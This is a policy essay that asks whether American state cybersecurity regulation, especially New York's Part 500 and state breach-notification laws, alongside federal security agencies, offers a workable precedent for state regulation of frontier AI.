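# State cybersecurity regulation alongside federal security agencies as a precedent for state regulation of frontier AI

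## Who regulates cybersecurity in the United States, and what a precedent would have to show

Cybersecurity regulation in the United States consists of federal and state laws that require companies to protect their computer systems and report intrusions. No single agency is in charge. Congress has written rules for particular industries, such as banking and health care, but has never passed a general security law for private companies. States have regulated cybersecurity for more than twenty years, first by requiring companies to notify people when a breach exposes their data, and later by also supervising companies directly. The FBI and the intelligence agencies deal with many of the same intrusions, as crimes or as the work of foreign governments.

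A few states have begun to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, partly because these models might help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. Federal security agencies worry about the same dangers. If states and federal agencies have successfully shared responsibility for cybersecurity, that is some evidence that they could do the same for frontier AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the sharing has worked and on what counts as success.

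### Who does what, and who can give orders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a limited role in regulating private companies. It gives them technical help when they ask for it. Its binding directives go to federal civilian agencies, according to CISA's *Resources for Lawyers*. CISA also leads partnerships between government and industry in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes these partnerships as voluntary.

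CISA has limited power to compel information. According to its *Subpoena Process*, the agency may issue subpoenas to identify and notify the owners of internet-connected systems that have specific security flaws, but this power does not let it dictate the owners' security practices. CISA will gain a larger power under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to the agency once its final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the rule had been under White House review since October 1, and that for the time being only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

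The FBI investigates intrusions but does not write security standards. Under a presidential directive, PPD-41, it leads the government's "threat response" to significant incidents, which the Congressional Research Service explains as investigating an attack and attributing it to particular people or organizations. The bureau can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it describes using legal process to identify attackers' infrastructure and shut down criminal markets.

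The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the military, protects "national security systems", roughly the government systems that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to the heads of agencies that own such systems, even when a contractor runs them. A directive may therefore affect the contractor through the agency. The NSA also works with military suppliers, but the memorandum gives the director no power to command private companies in general, only permission to "partner and collaborate" with them.

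The regulators that set security rules for companies and punish violations are mostly agencies whose main job is not cybersecurity. The federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) examine banks' security along with their finances and can order banks to fix weaknesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors about cyber risks and incidents, and sets data-protection rules for brokers and investment advisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies whose weak security, or false promises about security, it considers unfair or deceptive. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces security and breach-notice rules for health records.

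States also regulate cybersecurity. State financial regulators license and examine banks, insurers and other financial firms that operate under state law, and some write security rules. The best known of these rules is Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation for financial companies that the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) enforces. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce breach-notification and consumer-protection laws. They can demand documents from companies and sue them.

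The federal security agencies generally rely on voluntary cooperation, while regulators issue binding requirements. The newest federal program fits this pattern. In July 2026 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with the help of frontier AI. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes industry participation as voluntary.

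Because of this division, a state regulator and a security agency seldom give a company contradictory orders, since one of them usually gives none. Friction is more likely over information. Support for victims is one of the four pillars of the FBI's cyber strategy, and a hacked company is normally a victim. DFS or an attorney general may also see the company as a suspect, since poor security could have let the intruder in. The company's lawyers will think about how those state officials might respond before they contact the FBI.

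### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so states can regulate cybersecurity only where federal law does not displace, or preempt, state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

Express preemption is the simple kind, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from making rules about airline "rates, routes, or services" (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). A state therefore cannot cap the price of a flight.

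In field preemption, Congress has not written such a ban, but courts conclude that federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. Aircraft noise is one such field, so a town cannot ban night takeoffs at a nearby airport it does not own. Field preemption displaces even state rules that agree with federal law, and the Supreme Court has warned against inferring it too quickly. A preempted field can also be narrower than it sounds. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because it found that the state's reasons were economic.

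Conflict preemption covers state laws that get in the way of a particular federal law. Sometimes nobody could obey both. The Supreme Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8%, which would leave no avocado legal to sell. In other cases, a company could obey both laws, but the state law would defeat Congress's purpose.

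A federal minimum, or floor, leaves stricter state rules in force. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher one. A federal maximum, or ceiling, bars states from requiring more. The standard example is car airbags. Federal safety rules once let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs sued under state law over a car that had no driver's airbag. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the suit, because regulators had wanted a "variety and mix" of restraints on the road and a state duty to install airbags would have ended that variety.

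It is not always clear whether a federal rule displaces state law. Eleven years after *Geier*, the Court let a similar suit over a rear seatbelt go ahead. Federal rules had given carmakers a choice in that case too, but the Court did not think the choice was an important federal aim. Congress can reduce the uncertainty with a savings clause, which preserves some category of state law, but the statute in *Geier* contained one and the suit still failed. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers over health and safety, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

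In all of these cases, the judges begin with a federal law and ask what Congress meant by it. It seems to follow that a federal agency does not override state rules merely by advising companies or investigating attacks on them. The phrase about a dominant federal interest leaves room for a different view, and those who argue for exclusive federal authority over security rely heavily on it.

### The dispute over frontier AI

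In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, including an ability to shut a model down. Among the objections was that frontier AI is a matter of national security, and so beyond a state's competence. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give a careful version of the underlying thought. Judging whether a model could speed the spread of chemical or biological weapons takes scientific and security expertise, and federal agencies have more of it and will find it easier to hire. (They do not conclude that Congress should sweep state AI law away. They think broad preemption "likely unnecessary for now".)

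Defenders of state laws can answer that hacking is also a national-security matter, and that states have regulated companies' defenses against it for two decades while the FBI and CISA worked with the same companies. The dispute continued after SB 1047 failed, and California and New York have since enacted lighter frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a March 2026 White House proposal to preempt state AI laws and a June 2026 executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to models before release. For now, frontier AI looks much like cybersecurity in that federal security agencies rely on voluntary cooperation while some states have begun to impose requirements.

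### Five tests of "workable"

Here, "precedent" means an earlier case that shows what is possible, not one that courts must follow. The existence of state cybersecurity rules does not show much by itself, since bad arrangements can last for decades. It is more useful to ask whether the rules work, and "workable" can mean at least five things.

1. The rule survives in court. Federal law does not preempt it, and no other part of the Constitution defeats it. A rule that judges have upheld is better evidence than one that nobody has bothered to challenge.

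2. The regulator can do the job. It has the staff, the technical knowledge and the legal powers to tell a sound security program from a stack of paper. This is the test that the objection about competence puts in doubt.

3. Reporting does not harm federal security operations. A public notice might alert an intruder whom the FBI is still watching, and the fear of a state penalty might stop a company from calling the FBI at all.

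4. The cost of overlap is tolerable. Some duplication comes with any shared system, so the test is one of degree. Carmakers in the 1960s, by Fu and Phillips-Robins's account, learned that they could live with two emissions standards, California's and everyone else's, but not with more. It also matters whose overlap it is. Many comments on the proposed CIRCIA rule, Mascellino reports, asked for closer alignment with other *federal* reporting rules, and that burden would remain if every state repealed its laws tomorrow. The cost to count against the states is what they add.

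5. Security improves. Companies suffer fewer or less damaging intrusions than they would have without the rule.

A state rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. Courts decide preemption cases without asking whether a rule does any good, so a more protective state rule can lose. In a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced state rules even where the federal standards were less strict. A lawful rule, on the other hand, may produce nothing but paperwork. Costs and benefits also fall on different people, since a company pays for overlapping reports while any gain in safety goes largely to its customers, who will probably never know of it.

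The evidence is better for some tests than for others. Lawsuits produce written decisions, and fines and staff numbers are fairly easy to find. It is much harder to tell whether security improved, because nobody observes the break-ins that a rule prevented, and reported incidents may rise only because companies have started reporting them. Twenty years of experience could therefore settle the legal question fairly well without showing whether security improved.

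Some of these failures are also more serious than others. A state can't enforce a rule that federal law preempts. Excessive cost may be fixable, for instance by letting a company send one report to several governments, and damage to investigations may be fixable by letting companies delay a notice. A shortage of expertise takes longer to fix. Success in cybersecurity may also be hardest to repeat in this area, because DFS already supervised banks and insurers when it wrote Part 500 and could add security to its existing examinations. No state had examiners inside AI companies when it passed a frontier AI law.

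## New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies

Part 500 took effect on March 1, 2017. DFS calls it the first regulation of its kind in the country, and it is probably the best American example of a state supervising companies' security before anything has gone wrong. Its record is also long enough to judge. DFS has used it to fine more than a dozen companies and to respond to a foreign espionage operation.

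### Security duties attached to a license

A company needs permission from DFS to run a state-chartered bank, sell insurance or transmit money in New York, and Part 500 attaches security duties to that permission. DFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) applies these duties to anyone who operates with, or is required to have, a license, charter or similar authorization under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, so a company cannot avoid them by failing to apply.

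Licensing gives DFS more leverage than it would have if it could only sue. Covered companies must hand over their security records on request, and examiners can visit a company without suspecting a violation. A company may also lose its New York business. Carnival, the cruise operator, fell under DFS's authority because it held licenses to sell insurance. In June 2022 Carnival and its sister lines paid $5 million over violations of Part 500 and gave up those licenses, according to Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Announces $5 Million Penalty* (2022). Giving up a license would do far more harm to an insurer than to a cruise line, which doesn't depend on selling insurance.

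Cybersecurity Dive reports that DFS regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the main kinds that Part 500 covers in *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026): New York-chartered banks and trust companies, New York branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers, and holders of a "BitLicense", the state's license for cryptocurrency businesses. Part 500 does not cover their suppliers, who may nonetheless take on similar duties by contract.

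The most important gap is national banks. They get federal charters from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and so do not need a New York license to take deposits there. The main banks of JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup are national banks, which means that Part 500 does not cover two of the largest banks doing business in New York City. (An insurance agency in the same corporate group would still need a state license, and Part 500 would cover that.)

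Part 500 applies to companies that do need a state license "regardless of whether the covered entity is also regulated by other government agencies." Health insurers, for example, must also follow HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, but Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* warns them that complying with HIPAA does not satisfy New York's rule. The state rule adds to their costs, though much of the work, such as controlling who can open a patient's file, presumably helps them comply with both.

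### What companies must do

Compliance with Part 500 starts with a risk assessment. Each company has to work out which systems and information it has, what threatens them, and how much harm an attack could do. It must update the assessment at least once a year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes the risk. It then bases its security program on the results, so a regional insurer and a cryptocurrency exchange can have quite different programs under the same rule.

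Each company must appoint a chief information security officer (CISO) to take charge of its cybersecurity program. The CISO may work for an outside supplier, but the company remains responsible. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and the directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee the program, with the help of advisers if necessary.

Other duties leave less to the company's judgment. Employees may access only the information they need for their jobs. The company must review that access every year and promptly end it when someone leaves. Everyone who signs in to the company's systems must use multi-factor authentication, which means proving their identity in two different ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. The company must encrypt sensitive data in storage and when it travels over outside networks. Testers must try to break in from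 inside and outside the network at least once a year. The company must also scan for known flaws, fix the riskiest first, and test its backups and its plan for handling an attack.

A company's chief information security officer (CISO) may approve in writing a substitute for multi-factor authentication if it is at least roughly as secure. The CISO may also approve other protections for stored data where encryption is infeasible.

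A company must also assess the suppliers that handle its sensitive data and set minimum security practices for them, because an intruder may come in through a supplier. Its supplier policies must address, where applicable, whether a supplier has to tell the company about an intrusion. These requirements let DFS influence the security of technology companies it does not license.

A company must report an incident to DFS within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, which may be months after the break-in. An incident is reportable if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to an important part of the company's operations, if someone deploys ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) in an important part of its systems, or if the company has to notify any other government body about it. Because of this last condition, many reports to DFS will duplicate a report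 to another government body, and the company will have to meet Part 500's deadline as well as any others that apply.

A company that pays extortionists must tell DFS within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must explain why it had to pay, which alternatives it considered, and how it checked that the payment was lawful, including under the sanctions rules of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. A ransom may go to a group under federal sanctions, so this state rule helps enforce federal national-security policy.

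By April 15 each year, each company must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 during the previous year or admit that it did not, list the sections it violated and say when it will fix the violations. The chief executive and the CISO must both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. Before the 2023 amendment, the only form was a certificate of compliance, so a company with known gaps had no form for reporting them.

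The amendment also created a "Class A" category for companies with at least $20 million in annual revenue and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. Affiliates count toward the larger thresholds if they share systems or security staff with the company. Class A companies must commission independent audits, monitor administrator accounts, block common passwords, and install tools that detect suspicious activity on individual machines and collect security logs in one place. Very small companies have fewer duties. A firm with fewer than 20 employees, for instance, needs no CISO or annual break-in test, but it must still assess its risks, report incidents, and use multi-factor authentication for remote access.

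The 2023 changes made the rule more prescriptive. They took effect in stages, ending in November 2025 with a group that included a wider requirement to use multi-factor authentication. Companies could previously decide from their own risk assessments whether they needed multi-factor authentication for much of their internal access. That flexibility suited companies that could assess their risks well, but it also let others justify skipping a basic precaution.

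### Enforcement since 2020

DFS brought its first case under Part 500 in July 2020, against First American, a title insurer, which protects property buyers against flaws in their ownership. Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company pays a penalty and often promises to fix problems. The brokerage National Securities paid $3 million, the largest published fine under the rule at the time, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties*. The brokerage also had 120 days to give DFS an incident response plan, a risk assessment and its training materials.

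Car insurers have paid the most. Many had websites that gave instant price quotes, and hackers used these sites to extract people's driver's license numbers. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* reports that the attacks on GEICO exposed the data of about 116,000 New Yorkers, and that criminals used some of it to file unemployment claims. Travelers, the other company in the $11.3 million settlement, had protected its agents' portal with only passwords. In October 2025 eight more companies agreed to pay over $19 million in total for similar breaches, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025).

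Smaller cases were similar. Healthplex, a dental insurance company, paid $2 million in August 2025. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* notes that the company had not put multi-factor authentication on its web email after moving to a new system, and that one compromised mailbox held more than 100,000 emails. Two Delta Dental companies paid $2.25 million in 2026. They had no written incident response policy and, according to Willkie (2026), also missed the 72-hour deadline. A money transmitter paid $250,000 in August 2026, nearly four years after ransomware encrypted just over half of its servers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026).

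Together with Carnival's $5 million and a pair of settlements in November 2026, these cases come to about $50 million. The true total is higher because the list is incomplete, and it is hard to define because DFS sometimes charges violations of Part 500 together with violations of other rules, such as those on cryptocurrency and transaction monitoring. Goodwin's *NYDFS Escalates and Expands Cybersecurity Enforcement* (2022) discusses one such case. DFS said in October 2026 that it had collected $575 million in penalties of all kinds over five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). Cybersecurity penalties are probably a modest part of that.

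One of the two November 2026 settlements was with the mortgage company Mr. Cooper, which paid $4.75 million. In 2023 hackers telephoned its IT help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords. LaMantia (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*, reports that the hackers exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. DFS also found that Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without completing a comprehensive risk assessment, the document on which the rest of Part 500 depends.

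The other was with Rocket Mortgage, which had since bought Mr. Cooper. Rocket paid $2 million, mainly for its own earlier failures. It missed the 72-hour deadline seven times, in some cases by more than a year, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026). DFS learned of six incidents only when its examiners visited in October 2021. In all six, outsiders had got into employees' email accounts. Three of those accounts lacked multi-factor authentication because of a software migration, LaMantia reports. It was working on the other three, but the employees approved the intruder's sign-in request.

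The Rocket case is only one settlement, but it is fairly good evidence that DFS can enforce its cybersecurity regulation. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about break-ins, and a regulator that relied on their reports would have missed these six. DFS had also built up specialist staff, and in 2019 it became, by its own account, the first US financial regulator to set up a cybersecurity division.

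The same cases show that enforcement can be slow and mild. Five years passed between the examination of Rocket and the fine. Mr. Cooper's penalty was about 32 cents for each person whose data the hackers exposed, although most of those people presumably lived outside New York. A large company could treat such sums as a cost of doing business. The threat of losing its license is much more serious, but DFS can hardly use it against a major lender over a missing risk assessment.

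Settlements also leave the legal questions open, because a company that signs a consent order gives up its chance to argue that DFS exceeded its powers. Even a long list of fines therefore provides little evidence of how a court would rule on Part 500.

### What DFS did about a Russian espionage operation

Most of these cases involved ordinary criminals. The SolarWinds intrusion is a better test of whether a state regulator can be useful when national security is at stake, because Russia's foreign intelligence service carried it out.

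SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. In early 2020 Russian hackers slipped malicious code, later named Sunburst, into Orion's updates. About 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to White House figures that New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) cites in its *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack and Institutions' Response* (2021). SolarWinds announced the problem on December 13, 2020, a day after the security company FireEye had alerted it.

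On December 18, DFS told the companies it regulates to assess their risk, fix the flaw and notify DFS if they had used an infected version of Orion. It then interviewed 88 affected companies. Of these, 36 had Sunburst and the other 52 had only Supernova, a second flaw that SolarWinds announced on December 24.

DFS found that 94% of the companies with Sunburst had removed it within three days of the announcement, by disconnecting Orion or installing a corrected version, and the rest had done so within six. DFS presents this quick response as a success, and it was one, but it is hard to give DFS much of the credit because the three days ended on December 16, two days before it sent its alert. Part 500 may have made the companies better prepared, but the report cannot show this because it does not compare them with companies outside the rule.

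Their routine maintenance was worse. SolarWinds had released updates in August and October 2020 that would have eliminated Sunburst, but none of the 36 companies had installed them. Sixteen of the other 52 had not updated Orion since 2019 or earlier. This neglect may have spared some of them from Sunburst, since they never installed the infected updates, but it left other vulnerabilities unpatched. Some companies had also failed to classify SolarWinds as a critical supplier, even though Orion had privileged access to their networks. Part 500 had by then been in effect for nearly four years. The 2023 amendment added an explicit duty to fix vulnerabilities in good time.

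No DFS-regulated company reported that the hackers had exploited its network. DFS notes that this is consistent with other reporting that the hackers were not actively targeting financial companies. The episode therefore tested how well DFS could organize a response, but hardly tested the companies' defenses against a determined spy agency.

DFS relied on a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI to identify the hackers, and did not try to trace them or work out what they were after. It directed companies to CISA's technical guidance, and 21 of the 88 companies blocked specific internet domains that CISA had listed. DFS itself found out which companies in one industry had the infected software, how they had responded and what they had been neglecting. CISA could not have compelled private companies to answer those questions at the time, though federal bank regulators could have put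 them to the banks they supervise.

This division of labor seems sensible to me. DFS describes no conflict with any federal agency, although I wouldn't expect a regulator to mention one in a report on its own work. The case was also easy in one important respect, because the intrusion was already public when DFS acted, so a state inquiry could not disturb a secret investigation.

### Copies of the rule

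Other regulators borrowed from Part 500. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, used it for a model law on data security. A model law takes effect only in states that enact it. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors also based its model law for nonbank financial companies on Part 500, according to DFS slides in Privacy Security Academy's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024).

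The slides also list a federal rule, the FTC's Safeguards Rule, which sets security requirements for many non-bank financial companies. In 2021 the FTC used New York's regulation as a starting point for revising the rule, adding much of what the state already required, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. This suggests that states can also have the expertise to write security rules.

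Because the FTC's rule borrows from New York's, a lender subject to both can more easily build one program that satisfies most of each, though it still has to track two sets of definitions and deadlines. The fact that regulators copied Part 500 does not show that it prevents break-ins.

### The 2026 letters on frontier AI

In the spring of 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, alarmed the banking industry. On May 21, DFS responded with two letters to the companies it regulates. One dealt with frontier AI models and the other with periods of heightened cyber threat in general. Both concerned the companies that attackers might target with AI's help. (DFS's separate role in overseeing AI developers comes from the RAISE Act.)

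DFS advised companies to update their risk assessments to account for the new models, and to consider fixing known flaws faster, since attackers could now exploit them faster. It suggested extra testing, with human oversight, for code written by AI. It also wanted companies to map which suppliers they depended on and to check that their monitoring could handle more serious attacks.

The letters created no new legal duties, but Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* (2026) explains how they could still affect companies. Part 500 already requires a company to revisit its risk assessment when technology materially changes its risk, and to base its security program on the result. Now that DFS has said frontier AI may be such a change, a company that ignores that possibility will have to explain why. Sidley notes that DFS has cited earlier letters in consent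 orders, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects DFS examiners to ask companies how they weighed the new advice.

This way of regulating is fast. In 2023 DFS declined to add a section on AI to Part 500 because, it said, companies should already be covering AI in their risk assessments. As a result, it did not have to amend the regulation in 2026. But companies have some reason to dislike this approach. A formal rule goes through public comment and makes clear what is mandatory. When a letter lists things to "consider", a company has to guess which of them an examiner will treat as optional.

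On the day DFS sent its letters, President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies, but the June order and GOLD EAGLE soon addressed similar issues. The OCC had already recommended timely patching and multi-factor authentication to the banks it supervises. State and federal advice was so similar that a bank following one would have had little trouble following the other.

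Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that DFS has again named the launch of powerful AI models as a development that can require a new risk assessment. DFS's warnings do not always protect companies, however. *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (Pape, 2026) reports that in August 2026 DFS acknowledged that a flaw in IT software had affected some of the companies it regulates after it had warned them about it.

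### Has Part 500 reduced break-ins?

Supporters of the rule often point to enforcement. After the Rocket settlement, James E. Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, told LaMantia that consumers "should feel good about it" and be confident that state regulators were holding companies accountable. His comment is fair as far as accountability goes, but it isn't evidence that hackers break in less often.

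Compliance data cannot show whether the regulation has improved security. Companies certify each year that they have the required controls, but a company with all of them can still suffer a break-in. The number of fines depends on how closely DFS investigates as well as on how companies behave. Incident reports are hard to compare over time because the 2023 amendment expanded which incidents companies must report, for example by explicitly adding ransomware.

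The consent orders suggest that Part 500 requires at least some of the right things. Multi-factor authentication was missing at Travelers, at Healthplex and in half of the Rocket incidents, and it would plausibly have stopped some of the intruders. But DFS tends to investigate companies after a breach, so the orders cover few companies that avoided one, whether or not they followed the rule. Even a good control can fail, as when three Rocket employees approved an intruder's sign-in.

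A better study would compare similar companies that were and were not subject to the rule, before and after 2017, using a measure of break-ins that did not depend on reports to DFS. State-chartered and national banks are the obvious candidates, but federal regulators supervise the security of both, which would make any additional effect of Part 500 hard to detect. Insurers and non-bank lenders would also be hard to compare, because other states and the FTC adopted similar requirements, leaving fewer companies without them.

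I suspect Part 500 has prevented some break-ins, mostly by pushing careless companies to adopt basic protections sooner than they otherwise would. The evidence here does not show how many, or whether the benefit was worth the cost of compliance.

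## State data-breach notification laws

All fifty states and the District of Columbia have breach-notification laws, which cover almost every kind of business, while Part 500 covers financial companies in one state. These laws require a company to send people a breach notice when an outsider has obtained their personal information. In most states, the company must also notify the attorney general or another agency. Recipients of a breach notice can, for example, freeze their credit reports, which makes it much harder for a thief to take out a loan in their name.

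An incident report, such as the one Part 500 requires within 72 hours, goes to a government body, which usually keeps it confidential. It may cover an attack that exposed nobody's data. If ransomware stopped a New York insurer from paying claims for a week but the attackers never reached customer files, the insurer would have to report the attack to DFS but would not have to send its customers a breach notice.

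Some state breach laws also require companies to keep data secure, a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) coded every state breach statute in force in 2018 and counted 16 states whose laws required reasonable security practices. Massachusetts had the most detailed technical rules, covering firewalls, encryption, antivirus software and staff training. In most other states, a company with poor security could comply with the breach law by sending notification letters on time, though it might still be breaking some other law.

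### What a typical statute says

Which state's law applies depends on where the affected person lives. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) give the example of an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data and must notify them under California law. One breach at a national company can therefore fall under dozens of statutes, while a local hospital usually has to follow only one.

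Each statute lists the data it covers. The standard list is a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and the code needed to use it. A thief could use these to impersonate someone at a bank. Under that list, the theft of names and home addresses alone requires no notice. Some states have added medical information, passport numbers, or biometric data such as fingerprints.

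The laws also differ in what must happen to the data before they apply. Hayes found that 50 of the 51 laws applied when an outsider acquired the data without permission. Sixteen, including New Jersey's, applied when an outsider merely had access to it. New Jersey's was the only law that did not also mention acquisition. The difference matters when an intruder could have opened a customer database but left no sign of copying it.

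Most state laws exempt a company from sending notices if it investigates and concludes that identity theft, misuse or other harm is unlikely. This spares people needless warnings, but it leaves the decision to a company that has an incentive not to disclose the breach. Only 11 states required companies to document a decision not to notify.

Every law requires notice to the people affected. In 2018, 36 laws also required notice to credit reporting agencies, and 32 to the attorney general or another state agency. A supplier that stores data for another company normally tells that company, which then sends the required notices. Most statutes require notice "without unreasonable delay" rather than within a set number of days, and allow delays for police investigations.

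Companies usually don't have to send notices if the stolen data was encrypted, since the thief can't read it. Many of the laws did not say whether this still applied if the thief had also taken the key. By 2018, 27 states required notice in that case.

State attorneys general do most of the enforcement. SecurityWeek's *National Data Breach Notice*, an older column by a lawyer whose company helped clients comply with these laws, put fines at $100 to $25,000 per violation, with caps of $10,000 to $750,000 per breach. Victims can sue in some states, but counts differ. Hayes counted ten laws that created a right to sue, while Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by a consumer group, lists 24. New legislation probably does not explain all of that gap. Many statutes treat a violation as an unfair trade practice, and readers may disagree about whether this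 lets individuals sue.

### From California to all fifty states

California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect the next year. Its sponsors wanted to warn people at risk and to give companies a reason to improve their security. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, later attributed its passage to a series of accidents, including "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

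Other states followed after a 2005 breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, affected 163,000 consumers. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* reports that 22 states enacted laws that year. Many of these took effect in 2006, and 45 states had laws in force by the end of 2009. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to act, in 2018.

Romanosky and colleagues found no evidence that the states with the most identity theft passed breach-notification laws first. They describe legislators copying other states, with a law becoming hard to oppose once it looks like something every state should have. *Red, blue & purple data breach laws* (Hamilton, 2025) finds that most of the original statutes came from states where the parties shared power, so the laws were not the project of one party.

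States also copied one another's laws before there was much evidence on whether they worked. Forty-three states had enacted one by the end of 2008, when researchers had only just begun to estimate the effects.

Legislatures kept revising their breach-notification laws. Hamilton reports that only two of the first 43 laws originally set a deadline in days, but three of the seven later ones did, and another twelve states added a deadline by amendment.

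### Why Congress never replaced them

Congress has passed breach-notice rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but no general law. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) reports that proposals for one failed in 2011 and 2014. Demand for a national standard grew after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach of 148 million consumer records in 2017.

One proposal from this period, the Data Acquisition and Technology Accountability and Security Act, would have preempted state requirements to notify consumers and attorneys general. Attorneys general from 32 states objected. According to PubKGroup's *Attorneys General Stress Need for State Data Breach Laws*, they argued that the bill would take away information and enforcement opportunities they relied on. They also objected that it covered only breaches affecting at least 5,000 consumers, which would leave smaller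 regional breaches unreported, and that it let companies decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. They wanted both state and federal agencies to have a role.

They had a stake in the outcome because, as the SecurityWeek column points out, preemption would have taken a popular role from them and diverted fines from state treasuries. But their complaints about the bill's contents did not depend on that. Under the bill, a regional retailer could have exposed 4,000 customers' Social Security numbers without having to notify anyone under federal law, and the bill would have preempted the state laws that might have required notice.

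The harder problem for any such bill is that the states already have different standards. National companies want a federal maximum, because only a maximum would free them from tracking the state laws. If Congress sets it low, members from strict states have to vote to weaken their own constituents' protection. If Congress sets it high, businesses that answer only to lenient states will object. A federal minimum avoids this conflict, but national companies would still have to track the state laws.

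The case for a federal minimum also weakened as more states acted. After 2018 every state had a breach law, so a basic federal duty to notify would have added little. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill from 2022, avoided the dispute by exempting state breach-notification laws from its preemption clause.

In 2018 Congress did settle one related question by making credit freezes free nationwide. States had regulated freezes before then, and credit bureaus could often charge for them.

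### Do the laws conflict?

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse surveyed the breach-notification laws of the fifty states and the District of Columbia as of January 1, 2026. It found that 20 of the 51 set a deadline in days for notifying consumers: 30 days in five states, 45 in ten and 60 in five. Thirty-six require notice to the attorney general or another state agency. Twenty-two explicitly cover biometric data, and only nine cover paper records.

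The laws have become stricter. Hayes found 16 laws with fixed notification deadlines in 2018, and Hamilton found 13 states that covered biometric data. Different researchers made these counts, so small changes between them are weak evidence of a trend. But Washington has shortened its deadline from 45 days to 30, and Connecticut has shortened its from 90 to 60.

California used to require notice in "the most expedient time possible" and now requires it within 30 days. The old wording evidently did not produce much speed. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked at California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which it knew both the date of the breach and the date of the notice, and found that only about 10% would have met a 30-day deadline. (Companies often discover a breach long after it happens, so some of that delay may not have been their fault.)

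The state laws still differ widely. Wyoming sets no deadline in days and does not require companies to tell any state agency. A company there has to notify people only if it finds that someone has misused their data or is reasonably likely to. Californians can sue over violations, and in some cases a company that has a breach must give them free credit monitoring. If the breach affects at least 500 Californians, the company must also tell the attorney general within 15 days of notifying those residents.

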